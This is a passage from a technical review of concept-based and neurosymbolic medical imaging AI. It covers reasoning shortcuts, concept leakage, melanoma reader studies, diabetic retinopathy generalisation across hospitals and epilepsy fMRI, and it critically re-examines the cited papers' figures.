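**Several tasks that share signs.** If the hospital also records which lesions belong on the urgent list, a model must get both the diagnosis and the list right. Only 4 of the 27 mappings do so. The remaining shortcuts confuse "veil only" with "both", because neither task separates them. In Marconato and colleagues' experiments, models trained only to add digits scored about 0% on the digits themselves, those trained only to multiply scored 38 to 78%, and those trained to do both scored 98% or more. However, the training set contained only a few pairs of digits. In medicine, each extra task needs its own labels, and it helps only if it depends on a distinction that the first task ignores.

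**Separate processing of image regions.** A model that reads each digit separately cannot swap their order. When the training data contained every pair of digits, separate processing reduced the share of models with shortcuts from between 83 and 100% to zero. This method needs no labels for the signs, but the signs must lie in different places. A program could crop the heart and the diaphragm from a chest X-ray if it outlines them correctly. A veil and an atypical pigment network can overlap on the same lesion, so cropping would not separate them. Separate processing also does not make up for combinations missing from the training data. The models trained on 16 pairs misread almost every digit, even though they processed each one separately.

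A developer can also require every output to stand for a different sign. This requirement needs no extra labels, and in Takemura and colleagues' tests it removed all shortcuts from two of eight tasks. It would prevent a model from merging the signs, as Model B does, but not from swapping them.

When the diagnoses do not determine which sign is present, a model could at least report uncertainty. For a lesion with only an atypical network, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to "veil only" and 0.5 to "atypical network only". Most systems cannot represent this split because they score each sign independently. Two independent scores of 0.5 imply a 0.25 probability that neither sign is present, which lowers the probability of "suspicious" from 1 to 0.75. Training penalises the lower probability and so pushes the model towards certainty about one sign. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization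 of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that such a model commits to one possibility without evidence for preferring it.

A method called BEARS avoids this by training several models, usually 5 to 10, to fit the diagnoses using different signs, then averaging their predictions. The average is uncertain about signs the models disagree about. NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one model, which fills in the signs step by step so that each can depend on the others. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that NeSyDM's confidence matched its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's did, and that NeSyDM was at least as accurate about signs on unfamiliar data. Both methods flag doubtful signs but don't correct them. Experts can use these flags to decide which signs to label next.

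Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, replace single answers with sets. For each image, their method lists the plausible combinations of signs and the plausible diagnoses, then deletes any that don't fit together under the rules. A developer can choose how often the lists must contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. This requires a calibration set with labelled signs, and the guarantee applies only to patients who resemble those in that set, so it may not hold at a clinic with a different mix of signs.

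The lists can also become too long to be useful. With seven signs and a total error allowance of 10%, the standard calculation allows each sign an error rate of only 1.4%. Bortolotti and colleagues' version avoids this calculation and lets users limit the length of the lists. It compared well with the alternatives on eight image and text datasets. For Model B, however, a reliable list would often have to include both "veil" and "atypical network". That would be accurate, but the doctor would still have to find out which sign was present.

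### Leakage through correctly named signs

Even labels for every sign on every image do not prevent concept leakage. Suppose a model scores every lesion with a veil above 0.5 and every other lesion below 0.5, so it detects veils perfectly. It could still score veiled melanomas 0.9 and harmless veiled lesions 0.6 because their borders differ. The part of the model that makes the diagnosis can then learn to diagnose melanoma whenever the score is above 0.8. The veil given as the explanation would be present, but the diagnosis would depend on the border.

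*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a network that learns to recognize the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, with full labels for both. A second model receives only the shape and size scores and has to predict whether the figure is closer to the top right or the bottom left. Neither shape nor size depends on position, but the second model does better than chance when the scores leak information about position.

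*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the extra information about the diagnosis in the exact scores, once the yes-or-no signs are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the diagnosis, c the yes-or-no signs, ĉ the exact scores and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the lesions with a veil are melanomas, knowing that there is a veil leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the score reveals which ones are melanomas, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage for these lesions is 1 bit. When the yes-or-no signs are the model's own thresholded scores, the formula also counts legitimate doubt as leakage. For example, a score of 0.55 may only mean that the veil is hard to see.

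Other measures compare the model's scores with experts' labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that starts with the signs least related to the diagnosis. Researchers train one simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true labels of these signs, and another to predict it from the model's scores. If the scores predict the diagnosis better than the labels do, they contain information about something other than those signs.

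*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured leakage in models that diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Adding concepts about the patient's clinical context reduced the extra information that the concepts carried about each other, but hardly changed the extra information they carried about the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that leakage fell overall. However, the kind that remained is what lets a diagnosis depend on something other than the named concept.

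A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of information about the answer of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts do not explain its answers. A leakage test should therefore be paired with a check that changing a sign changes the diagnosis.

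The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no signs. In the example, 0.6 and 0.9 both become "veil present", which removes the information about the border. It also removes any useful doubt about the sign, as with the seven-point checklist. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a stricter design that does not train the final step. Each diagnosis has a fixed list of signs. If two diseases have the same list, the model cannot reliably tell them apart, even if the difference is visible in the image.

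Some developers therefore let extra information bypass the signs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such a model to its signs can make it much less accurate. For a doctor, that loss is also a warning that the diagnosis was not based on the listed signs alone.

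## Melanoma reader studies: what explanations in clinical terms do to doctors' decisions

A system that names the right signs benefits patients only if doctors make better decisions with it. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) found 93 papers from 2023 on deep learning for melanoma diagnosis, of which only three compared dermatologists with and without the software. Two studies led by the German Cancer Research Center compared an AI system that gives only a diagnosis with one that also explains it in dermatologists' own terms.

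### Eighteen signs and a count

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles. They first compiled a fixed list of signs visible through a dermatoscope, and a panel of dermatologists approved the list. Ten of the signs, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, indicate melanoma, and eight, such as a single pattern in a single colour, indicate a nevus.

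Fourteen dermatologists then marked these signs on 3,611 images. They already knew each lesion's diagnosis, so their labels partly reflect how experts justify a known answer, as NeRD's training texts do. A network learned to predict the signs, and a penalty in the training loss pushed its heat map for each sign towards the area the dermatologists had outlined. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. It shows the doctor the diagnosis, names the signs and outlines where it found them.

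Chanda and colleagues call their list an ontology, but the system has no reasoner to draw logical inferences from it, and its only diagnostic rule is the count. With one exception, a nevus sign on the list implies that the lesion has no distinct melanoma features. Encoding this relation as an axiom would let a reasoner detect some contradictory predictions, but the system does not check for them. The study therefore tests one part of the symbolic approach, a shared clinical vocabulary, and cannot show what rules or a reasoner would add.

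Predicting the signs did not make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and nevi it classified correctly, was 81%, compared with 80% for the same type of network trained only on diagnoses.

### Three rounds with the same lesions

The 2024 study had 116 participants, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat, in three phases at least two weeks apart:

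| Phase | Help from the system | Doctors' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 66.2% |
| 2 | Diagnosis | 72.3% |
| 3 | Diagnosis, signs and their locations | 73.2% |

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 6.1 points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With explanations (phase 3), 52 participants did better than with the diagnosis alone (phase 2), 34 did worse and 30 did equally well. Even with explanations, the doctors were less accurate than the system had been on its test set.

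Participants also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's, each from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. These figures appear to be averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average to a 25% increase, although the average rating is still 3. The average ratings in the paper rose by only roughly 3.5% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust.

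Every participant saw the same lesions in the same order, and the explanations always came last. Some of the change between phases 2 and 3 may therefore come from seeing the lesions again. A control group that received only the diagnosis in both phases would have shown how much.

### Was the extra trust warranted?

Explanations make trust more warranted if they widen the gap between how often doctors follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. The 2024 paper gives the doctors' agreement with all of the system's diagnoses and with its wrong ones, but not with its right ones. Their agreement with right diagnoses can be estimated by assuming that the system was right about 81% of the lesions, as on its test set. For phase 2, when overall agreement was 77.1% and agreement with wrong diagnoses was 63%, the calculation is

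(77.1 − 0.19 × 63) / 0.81 ≈ 80%

The same calculation for phase 3 gives 82%:

| Help from the system | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 80% | 63% | about 17 points |
| Diagnosis and signs | about 82% | 68% | about 14 points |

These estimates also reproduce the doctors' reported accuracy to within a percentage point, so the assumption is reasonable. In both phases, doctors followed the system more when it was right. But explanations seem to have increased agreement with both right and wrong diagnoses, and the increase was larger for the wrong ones. The rise from 63% to 68% was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The study therefore does not establish that explanations made over-reliance worse, but it also provides no evidence that they made doctors' trust more warranted.

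Doctors can agree with a system's wrong diagnosis without over-relying on the system. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who independently misjudges a lesion will agree with a system that also gets it wrong, and lesions that a network misdiagnoses may be hard for doctors too. Comparing the answers with the same doctors' unaided diagnoses from phase 1 would show which mistakes they had already made on their own and which the system caused.

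The trust ratings are consistent with this. The system labelled its evidence for each sign as strong or weak so that doctors could tell when to be careful, but average trust was almost the same whether it had strong evidence for at least one sign (6.95) or not (6.96). Trust depended much more on whether the system agreed with the doctor. Over phases 2 and 3 combined, average trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. Judging advice by whether it matches one's own opinion is natural, but it gives little protection when the doctor and the system make the same mistake.

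When a doctor and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the doctor trusted the system somewhat more if it named the signs the doctor had chosen in phase 1 (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The system's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that resembles a melanoma, because one annotator had chosen this label for most of the nevi. Many participants disagreed with this explanation.

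Doctors who share a vocabulary can still see different signs in the same lesion. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of signs for the same lesion, using the same formula as the Dice score. The overlap averaged only 0.28 between two doctors and 0.27 between a doctor and the system. Agreement between the system and doctors was therefore about as high as agreement among doctors, but a doctor who checks the system's signs will often disagree with some of them even when the diagnosis is right.

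### A gain of 2.8 points in the eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison of AI diagnoses with and without explanations while tracking dermatologists' eye movements. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions, eight of them melanomas, first with the system's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations added.

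Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). The paper gives no confidence interval for the gain, but the p-value and sample size imply one from about 0.6 to 5 points. One extra correct diagnosis out of 16 adds 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

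Accuracy rose by 3.2 points among the 51 dermatologists whose eyes the researchers tracked by webcam (p = 0.018). It rose by 2.3 points among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, but this gain was not significant (p = 0.31). The two gains are similar, so the second group was probably too small for an effect of this size to be significant.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations improved accuracy in 2025 but not in 2024. In 2025 the system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust. But the results may not conflict. The 2024 figures imply a confidence interval from about −1 to 3 points, which overlaps with the 2025 interval, so both studies are compatible with a gain of 1 or 2 points. The order of the phases was again fixed, so a gain this small could come partly from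 seeing the lesions a second time. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies have found that radiologists remember individual images poorly.

The team also gave the 2025 system a separate output for the diagnosis, so that it could be trained on images without labelled signs. The system no longer counted signs to reach its diagnosis, but predicted the signs and the diagnosis side by side. Its explanations could therefore be unfaithful, showing the doctor a sign that had played no part in a diagnosis of melanoma. They may still have been useful as a second observation, by drawing attention to a real sign, even if they did not explain the diagnosis.

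### Looking harder when the system disagrees

The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when a dermatologist's gaze rests on one point. The table shows the average number per lesion:

| Help from the system | Dermatologist agreed | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and signs | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made about 5 or 6 more eye fixations when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, with or without explanations. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of greater cognitive load, or mental effort. If so, explanations did not reduce the effort of resolving a disagreement. They added about 2.5 fixations even when the dermatologist agreed, perhaps because there was more on the screen to look at.

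The disagreement itself may not have caused the extra effort, because difficult lesions take longer to examine and are also more likely to make the doctor and the system disagree. When dermatologists saw the diagnosis alone, they made slightly more fixations on lesions that their colleagues disagreed about (correlation 0.14).

For cases where the system's diagnosis was wrong, the team reports no significant difference between the two phases, so the study is not evidence that more fixations help dermatologists notice errors. In the intensive care simulation reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), doctors prescribed treatment for six patients with sepsis after receiving safe or unsafe AI advice. They did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

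### Explanations from a faulty model

The melanoma studies used a system that was usually right and whose errors were not introduced deliberately. A stricter test is to give doctors a model with a known fault and see whether the explanations help them notice it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure.

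Each participant saw some predictions from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions with or without heat maps. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
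|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Doctors could have noticed that these areas were irrelevant to pneumonia, but some still followed the prediction.

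The error might have been easier to spot if the explanation had named the sign. Low bone density is obviously not a reason to diagnose pneumonia, whereas a coloured patch over the spine needs interpretation. But a system with a fixed clinical vocabulary might have no term for bone density. If bone density still influenced the diagnosis through concept leakage, the system could report a plausible sign of pneumonia instead, and the explanation would hide the fault that the heat map had revealed.

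### Written reasoning and radiologists

Language models can explain a diagnosis in clinical terms without a fixed list of signs. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

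Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with a bare diagnosis, though the second figure is uncertain (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of this advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage remained after adjusting statistically for this difference. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

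Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses (first one counted) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

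The radiologists typed their answers as free text, so they were much less likely than the dermatologists to match a wrong diagnosis by coincidence. The list of five led to far more over-reliance than the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete and discourage doctors from considering others.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. Radiologists did identify more errors with the reasoning than with the list of five, but not more than with a bare diagnosis. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 25 to 31% without it. The reasoning may, however, have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

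### More trust, little evidence of safety

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They judged the studies' tasks and explanations too varied for a meta-analysis. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations prevent clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The evidence is weak overall because the median study had ten clinicians and the reviewers rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

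One of the better studies in the review resembles the 2024 melanoma study. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of the heat maps, 31% went from right to wrong.

The two studies that found a safety benefit gave clinicians more than a justification of the system's answer. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases and had to make the comparison themselves. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such methods work by making clinicians weigh alternatives. The samples are small, but a melanoma system could apply the same idea to named signs by listing those that count against its diagnosis as well as those that support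 it.

Broader reviews also report inconsistent effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) concludes that explanations often increase clinicians' trust without making it more appropriate, but cites some studies in which explanations reduced trust in incorrect recommendations. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 10 of 57 studies described problems such as over-reliance, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system make a mistake. Distrust also carries risk when the system is usually right. In the 2024 melanoma study, doctors rejected roughly one in five of the system's correct diagnoses.

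### No reader study of a reasoner

There appears to be no published controlled study comparing doctors' image diagnoses with and without an ontology reasoner. Ud Din and colleagues' review covers 51 studies and lists 33 explanation methods, none of which is an ontology reasoner. Only four of the studies used if-then rules or decision trees as explanations, and the review does not analyse the effect of these explanations separately. The review does not include the two melanoma studies or Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, so it may have missed a relevant study too.

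Three parasitologists rated their trust in the malaria system, and experts evaluated NeRD's texts, but neither evaluation compared the decisions doctors made about patients with the symbolic part to those they made without it.

A suitable experiment could extend the 2025 melanoma study. All the dermatologists would see the same diagnoses and signs, but a randomly chosen half would also see a warning from a reasoner whenever the signs contradicted each other or the diagnosis. Some of the wrong diagnoses would need to trigger a warning, and others would need to be supported by a consistent set of misread signs. If the reasoner works as intended, dermatologists who have it should reject more of the errors that trigger a warning. They might accept more of the other errors than dermatologists without it, because the absence of a warning could reassure them.

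## Diabetic retinopathy: whether expert rules help on images from other hospitals

Even if doctors work well with a system in one hospital, it may fail in another, where the camera produces different colours or shows less of the eye. A network may have learned features that depend on the first camera. Clinical rules should transfer better, because the definition of a disease grade does not change with the camera. Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MedXAI*, and Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *XAI-MeD*, tested this hypothesis on diabetic retinopathy. The international grading scale, as Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, sets it out, is an example of such rules:

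| Grade | Signs in the retina |
|---|---|
| 0, none | None |
| 1, mild | Only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels |
| 2, moderate | Also haemorrhages, hard exudates (fatty deposits) or cotton wool spots (pale patches), but no sign of grade 3 |
| 3, severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels (IRMA) in at least one |
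| 4, proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

Definitions of retinopathy grades differ between countries. An eye with microaneurysms and two small haemorrhages is graded moderate on the international scale but gets the lowest grade of retinopathy in Scotland. A rule can therefore transfer only between hospitals that grade the same way.

### From lesions to a grade

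In XAI-MeD, experts break their knowledge into statements such as "haemorrhages are present". Simple, independent conditions become fixed rules, while more complicated ones are turned into numbers that a classifier learns from. In MedXAI, a language model also retrieves knowledge from PubMed, a database of medical papers, but no experiment tests this step.

For retinopathy, the "expert knowledge" is mostly a set of features. The YOLOv11 detector finds lesions, and a classifier made of many small decision trees learns to predict the grade from them. *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, KG-DG, in more detail. The most accurate KG-DG classifier used exudates, two types of haemorrhage and cotton wool spots.

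That list omits beaded veins, IRMA and new vessels, so a classifier limited to it cannot apply the definitions of the two worst grades and has to infer those grades from lesions that often accompany them. The American Academy of Ophthalmology considers beaded veins and IRMA the best predictors of progression to proliferative disease, and *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression* warns against using only exudates, haemorrhages and microaneurysms to separate moderate from severe disease. MedXAI and XAI-MeD also mention clinical guidelines and patient demographics as inputs, but do not specify them.

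XAI-MeD's general formula for a rule also differs from the grading scale. It gives each statement a degree of satisfaction, s, and adds these up with learned weights, w:

support for a grade = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Suppose the weights for severe disease are 0.4 for haemorrhages, 0.3 for beaded veins and 0.3 for IRMA. An eye with definite beading in two quadrants and neither of the other signs scores 0.3. An eye that half meets all three conditions scores 0.5. Only the first eye is severe on the international scale, which requires any one of the three conditions to be fully met.

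Urooj and colleagues also tried adding measurements of the retinal vessels, such as their width and how much they twist. Accuracy on APTOS, an Indian collection of retinal photographs, fell from 84.7% to 72.5%. They attribute the drop to variation between hospitals, but they ran this test only on APTOS, so it cannot show how well vessel measurements transfer to other image collections.

### Which branch prevails

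KG-DG runs a vision transformer and the lesion classifier side by side. The simplest version uses the grade from whichever model has the higher confidence. If the transformer predicts moderate disease with a confidence of 0.70 and the lesion classifier predicts severe disease with 0.65, the result is moderate. Another version takes a weighted average of their scores for each grade.

MedXAI and XAI-MeD use a decision tree built from a pool of ten classifiers, with one transformer and one lesion classifier for each of the five grades. At each step, the program selects the classifier that most reduces a measure of imbalance between the grades. In the finished tree, one transformer determines whether the eye is healthy, other transformers identify grades 1 and 3, and lesion classifiers identify grades 2 and 4.

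The tree therefore does not use both branches to answer the same question. If the first transformer classifies an eye as healthy, the tree outputs that answer without using a lesion classifier, even if the detector has found haemorrhages. An axiom that a healthy eye has no haemorrhages would expose the contradiction, but the tree has no such axiom.

GPT-4 then writes an explanation from the grade and the lesion features. When a transformer assigned the grade, an explanation based on haemorrhages may be plausible without reflecting how the transformer reached it.

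### Accuracy on unseen collections

The team used four public collections: APTOS, EyePACS from the United States, and Messidor and Messidor-2 from France. They trained on one and tested on the other three. The table gives the average accuracy on the three test collections, with both ways of combining the branches from the KG-DG paper:

| Training collection | Transformer | Lesions | Combined, unweighted | Combined, weighted | Best earlier method |
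|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 53.9% | 56.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Messidor | 57.0% | 67.1% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Messidor-2 | 41.1% | 65.2% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 62.1% |
| EyePACS | 50.6% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| Average | 50.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

(The papers give 59.9% for the unweighted combination trained on APTOS, but its three test results average 59.2%.)

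MedXAI and XAI-MeD report only the better of two combination methods in each row of results. With that selection, the combined system beats the best earlier method in three of the four rows. A hospital could not choose the better combination method each time without already knowing the test results. When either combination method was used throughout, the combined system was slightly less accurate on average than the lesion classifier alone.

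The lesion classifier's lead of almost 12 points over the transformer overstates the support for the hypothesis because the transformer was weak; the team trained only its final layer. The lead over a standard transformer among the earlier methods, which averaged 57.1%, is about 5 points. The lesion branch also benefited from about 500 images on which experts had marked lesions, and the KG-DG paper does not state which collections these came from. If some came from the test collections, the detector had already been trained on images from the supposedly new hospitals. Messidor-2 also contains many of the original Messidor images, so training on one and testing on the other does not test performance on a new hospital.

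Accuracy is a poor measure here because many of the eyes are healthy: roughly 73% in EyePACS, 58% in Messidor-2, 49% in APTOS and 46% in Messidor. A program that called every eye healthy would average about 57% accuracy over the four experiments, more than the team's transformer, while missing every case of disease. The lesion classifier beat that average, so its features probably carry some information that transfers between collections. But when the training images came from APTOS, even the better combination only matched the 59% accuracy of calling every eye healthy.

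In a second experiment, the team trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. XAI-MeD reports an average of 67.95% for the combined system, compared with 63.7% for lesions alone, 61.2% for the transformer and 65.5% for the best earlier method. On APTOS, however, combining the branches lowered the score from 60.7% with lesions alone to 53.1%.

The KG-DG paper reports the same results for the separate branches but only 58.4% for the combination. That figure may be a copying error, because each of the combination's four results is identical to, or exactly one point away from, that of an older method called IRM in the same table, with identical error margins. The new decision tree could also explain the difference, which neither later paper discusses. MedXAI's abstract claims a 3% improvement across hospitals and XAI-MeD's claims 6%, although their cross-hospital tables are the same.

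### Severe disease: 5 points or 11?

Severe and proliferative retinopathy are the rarest grades and the most urgent to find. The two papers report different F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct:

| | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, both papers | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| Combined system, MedXAI | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Combined system, XAI-MeD | 56.0 | 62.4 |

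Both papers describe the gains as 10.8% and 10.6%. In MedXAI these are relative increases, since 50.1 is 10.8% more than 45.2. XAI-MeD's scores instead reflect increases of 10.8 and 10.6 points. Someone probably misread the percentages as points, and the real gains were probably about 5 points. Neither paper gives the lesion classifier's own F1 scores for these grades, so the gain could come from the lesions or from splitting the task into steps.

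### Finding where seizures start

The team's other task concerns children whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons may be able to remove the area where seizures start if they can locate it. Functional MRI records brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and software separates each recording into about 100 patterns. About half are noise, most of the others are normal brain networks, and only about 5% point to the source of the seizures.

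XAI-MeD repeats results from *The expert's knowledge combined with AI outperforms AI alone* (Kamboj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), a study of 52 children at Phoenix Children's Hospital. In that study, a network separates noise from brain activity. A second model scores four features that experts look for, such as activity that spreads from the grey matter through the white matter towards the fluid-filled ventricles. If the network classifies a pattern as noise, the expert model can overrule it only with a score above 0.9. If the network classifies the pattern as brain activity, the expert model decides.

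The combined system was right for 84.6% of the children, compared with 46.1% for a network alone. An older program that used only expert rules reached 75.0%, and the difference of five children between it and the combined system was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The expert knowledge clearly mattered, though mostly through the white-matter feature. In the ablation, removing that feature lowered accuracy to 50%, while removing either of the two features based on the signal's timing changed nothing.

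Urooj and colleagues then applied the Phoenix system to scans from the University of North Carolina without retraining it. The network's accuracy at recognising noise fell from 80% to 70%, but the whole system scored 87.5%. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, XAI-MeD does not report the number of North Carolina patients or the accuracy of the expert model alone. A neurologist at North Carolina also co-wrote the Phoenix study, so the two hospitals may interpret scans similarly.

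### The lesion detector has to transfer too

A rule about haemorrhages helps at a new hospital only if the lesion detector can still find haemorrhages in that hospital's images. KG-DG, MedXAI and XAI-MeD report the accuracy of the final grade at each test site, but not the accuracy of the lesion detector. When a grade is wrong, readers therefore can't tell whether the detector missed a lesion or the classifier assigned the wrong grade to lesions that were detected correctly.

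A later paper from the same group suggests that the detector is a serious weakness. In *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026) combined expert knowledge with MedGemma. They argue that this knowledge should help most when the training hospital's images lack a sign altogether. They report that Messidor has no examples of new vessels, so a network trained on it cannot learn to recognise them, but a written rule can still include them. The grading rule was correct, but it lowered accuracy because their detector could not find new vessels reliably. Accuracy rose from 65.0% with all the expert knowledge to 73.2% when they removed new vessels, the defining sign of proliferative disease.

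A change of camera can impair the detection of individual signs more than the diagnosis itself. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on Brazilian photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on photographs from a Nikon. The AUROC for retinopathy hardly changed, from 0.940 to 0.946. For haemorrhages it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, close to chance, although the confidence intervals were wide. This result counts against the hypothesis, which requires signs to transfer better than diagnoses. However, Tang's classifiers judged whole images, and a detector trained to find individual lesions might transfer better. More of the Nikon images were also of inadequate quality (18.6% against 8.8%), which may account for part of the fall.

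Experts also mark lesions differently. Playout and Cheriet (2024), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization For Retinal Lesions Segmentation*, compared five collections and found that some had many small, precise outlines and others had fewer, larger ones. A network trained on the coarsest collection had a Dice score of 0.19 on Messidor images, while one trained on two finely labelled collections scored 0.42. A detector that has learned to draw one outline around several neighbouring haemorrhages may count 15 where an ophthalmologist counts 24, so the eye would no longer meet the counting rule's threshold of 20.

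Researchers could separate the detector's errors from the classifier's by giving the classifier lesions marked by experts, much as Wermelinger and colleagues used clinicians' labels for signs of skin disease. Playout and Cheriet's data include 200 Messidor images on which seven ophthalmologists marked lesions.

### Confidence and evidence from patients

KG-DG's simplest combination depends on calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, because if one branch is overconfident on a new camera, its wrong answers will override the other branch's. The KG-DG paper calls its scores calibrated because a function called softmax makes them add up to 1. But scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 1 even if the first answer is right only half the time. The transformer's training also gave extra weight to rare grades, which tends to inflate their scores. None of the three papers measures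 calibration, at the original hospital or a new one.

Banerjee and colleagues offer a different safeguard, which measures how many images from a new hospital resemble the training images. When the system was trained on Messidor, 98% of APTOS images passed this check, but the system graded only 56% of APTOS images correctly. For EyePACS, 95% passed and accuracy was 80%. Resemblance to the training images therefore cannot replace calibrated confidence.

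The retinopathy experiments all used existing image collections, and Kamboj and colleagues analysed past patients' scans. None of these papers reports authorisation as a medical device or a prospective trial, in which researchers plan the test in advance and follow new patients. Kamboj and colleagues call for real-world testing before hospitals use their system with little expert supervision.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a diabetic retinopathy screening system with a partly similar design, after a prospective trial in primary-care clinics. IDx-DR also detects lesions first, but it uses a trained algorithm rather than an ontology or written rules to combine them into a result. The trial supports using lesion detectors in practice, but it did not test what a rule layer would add.

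## Acute cholecystitis: language models checked against a guideline

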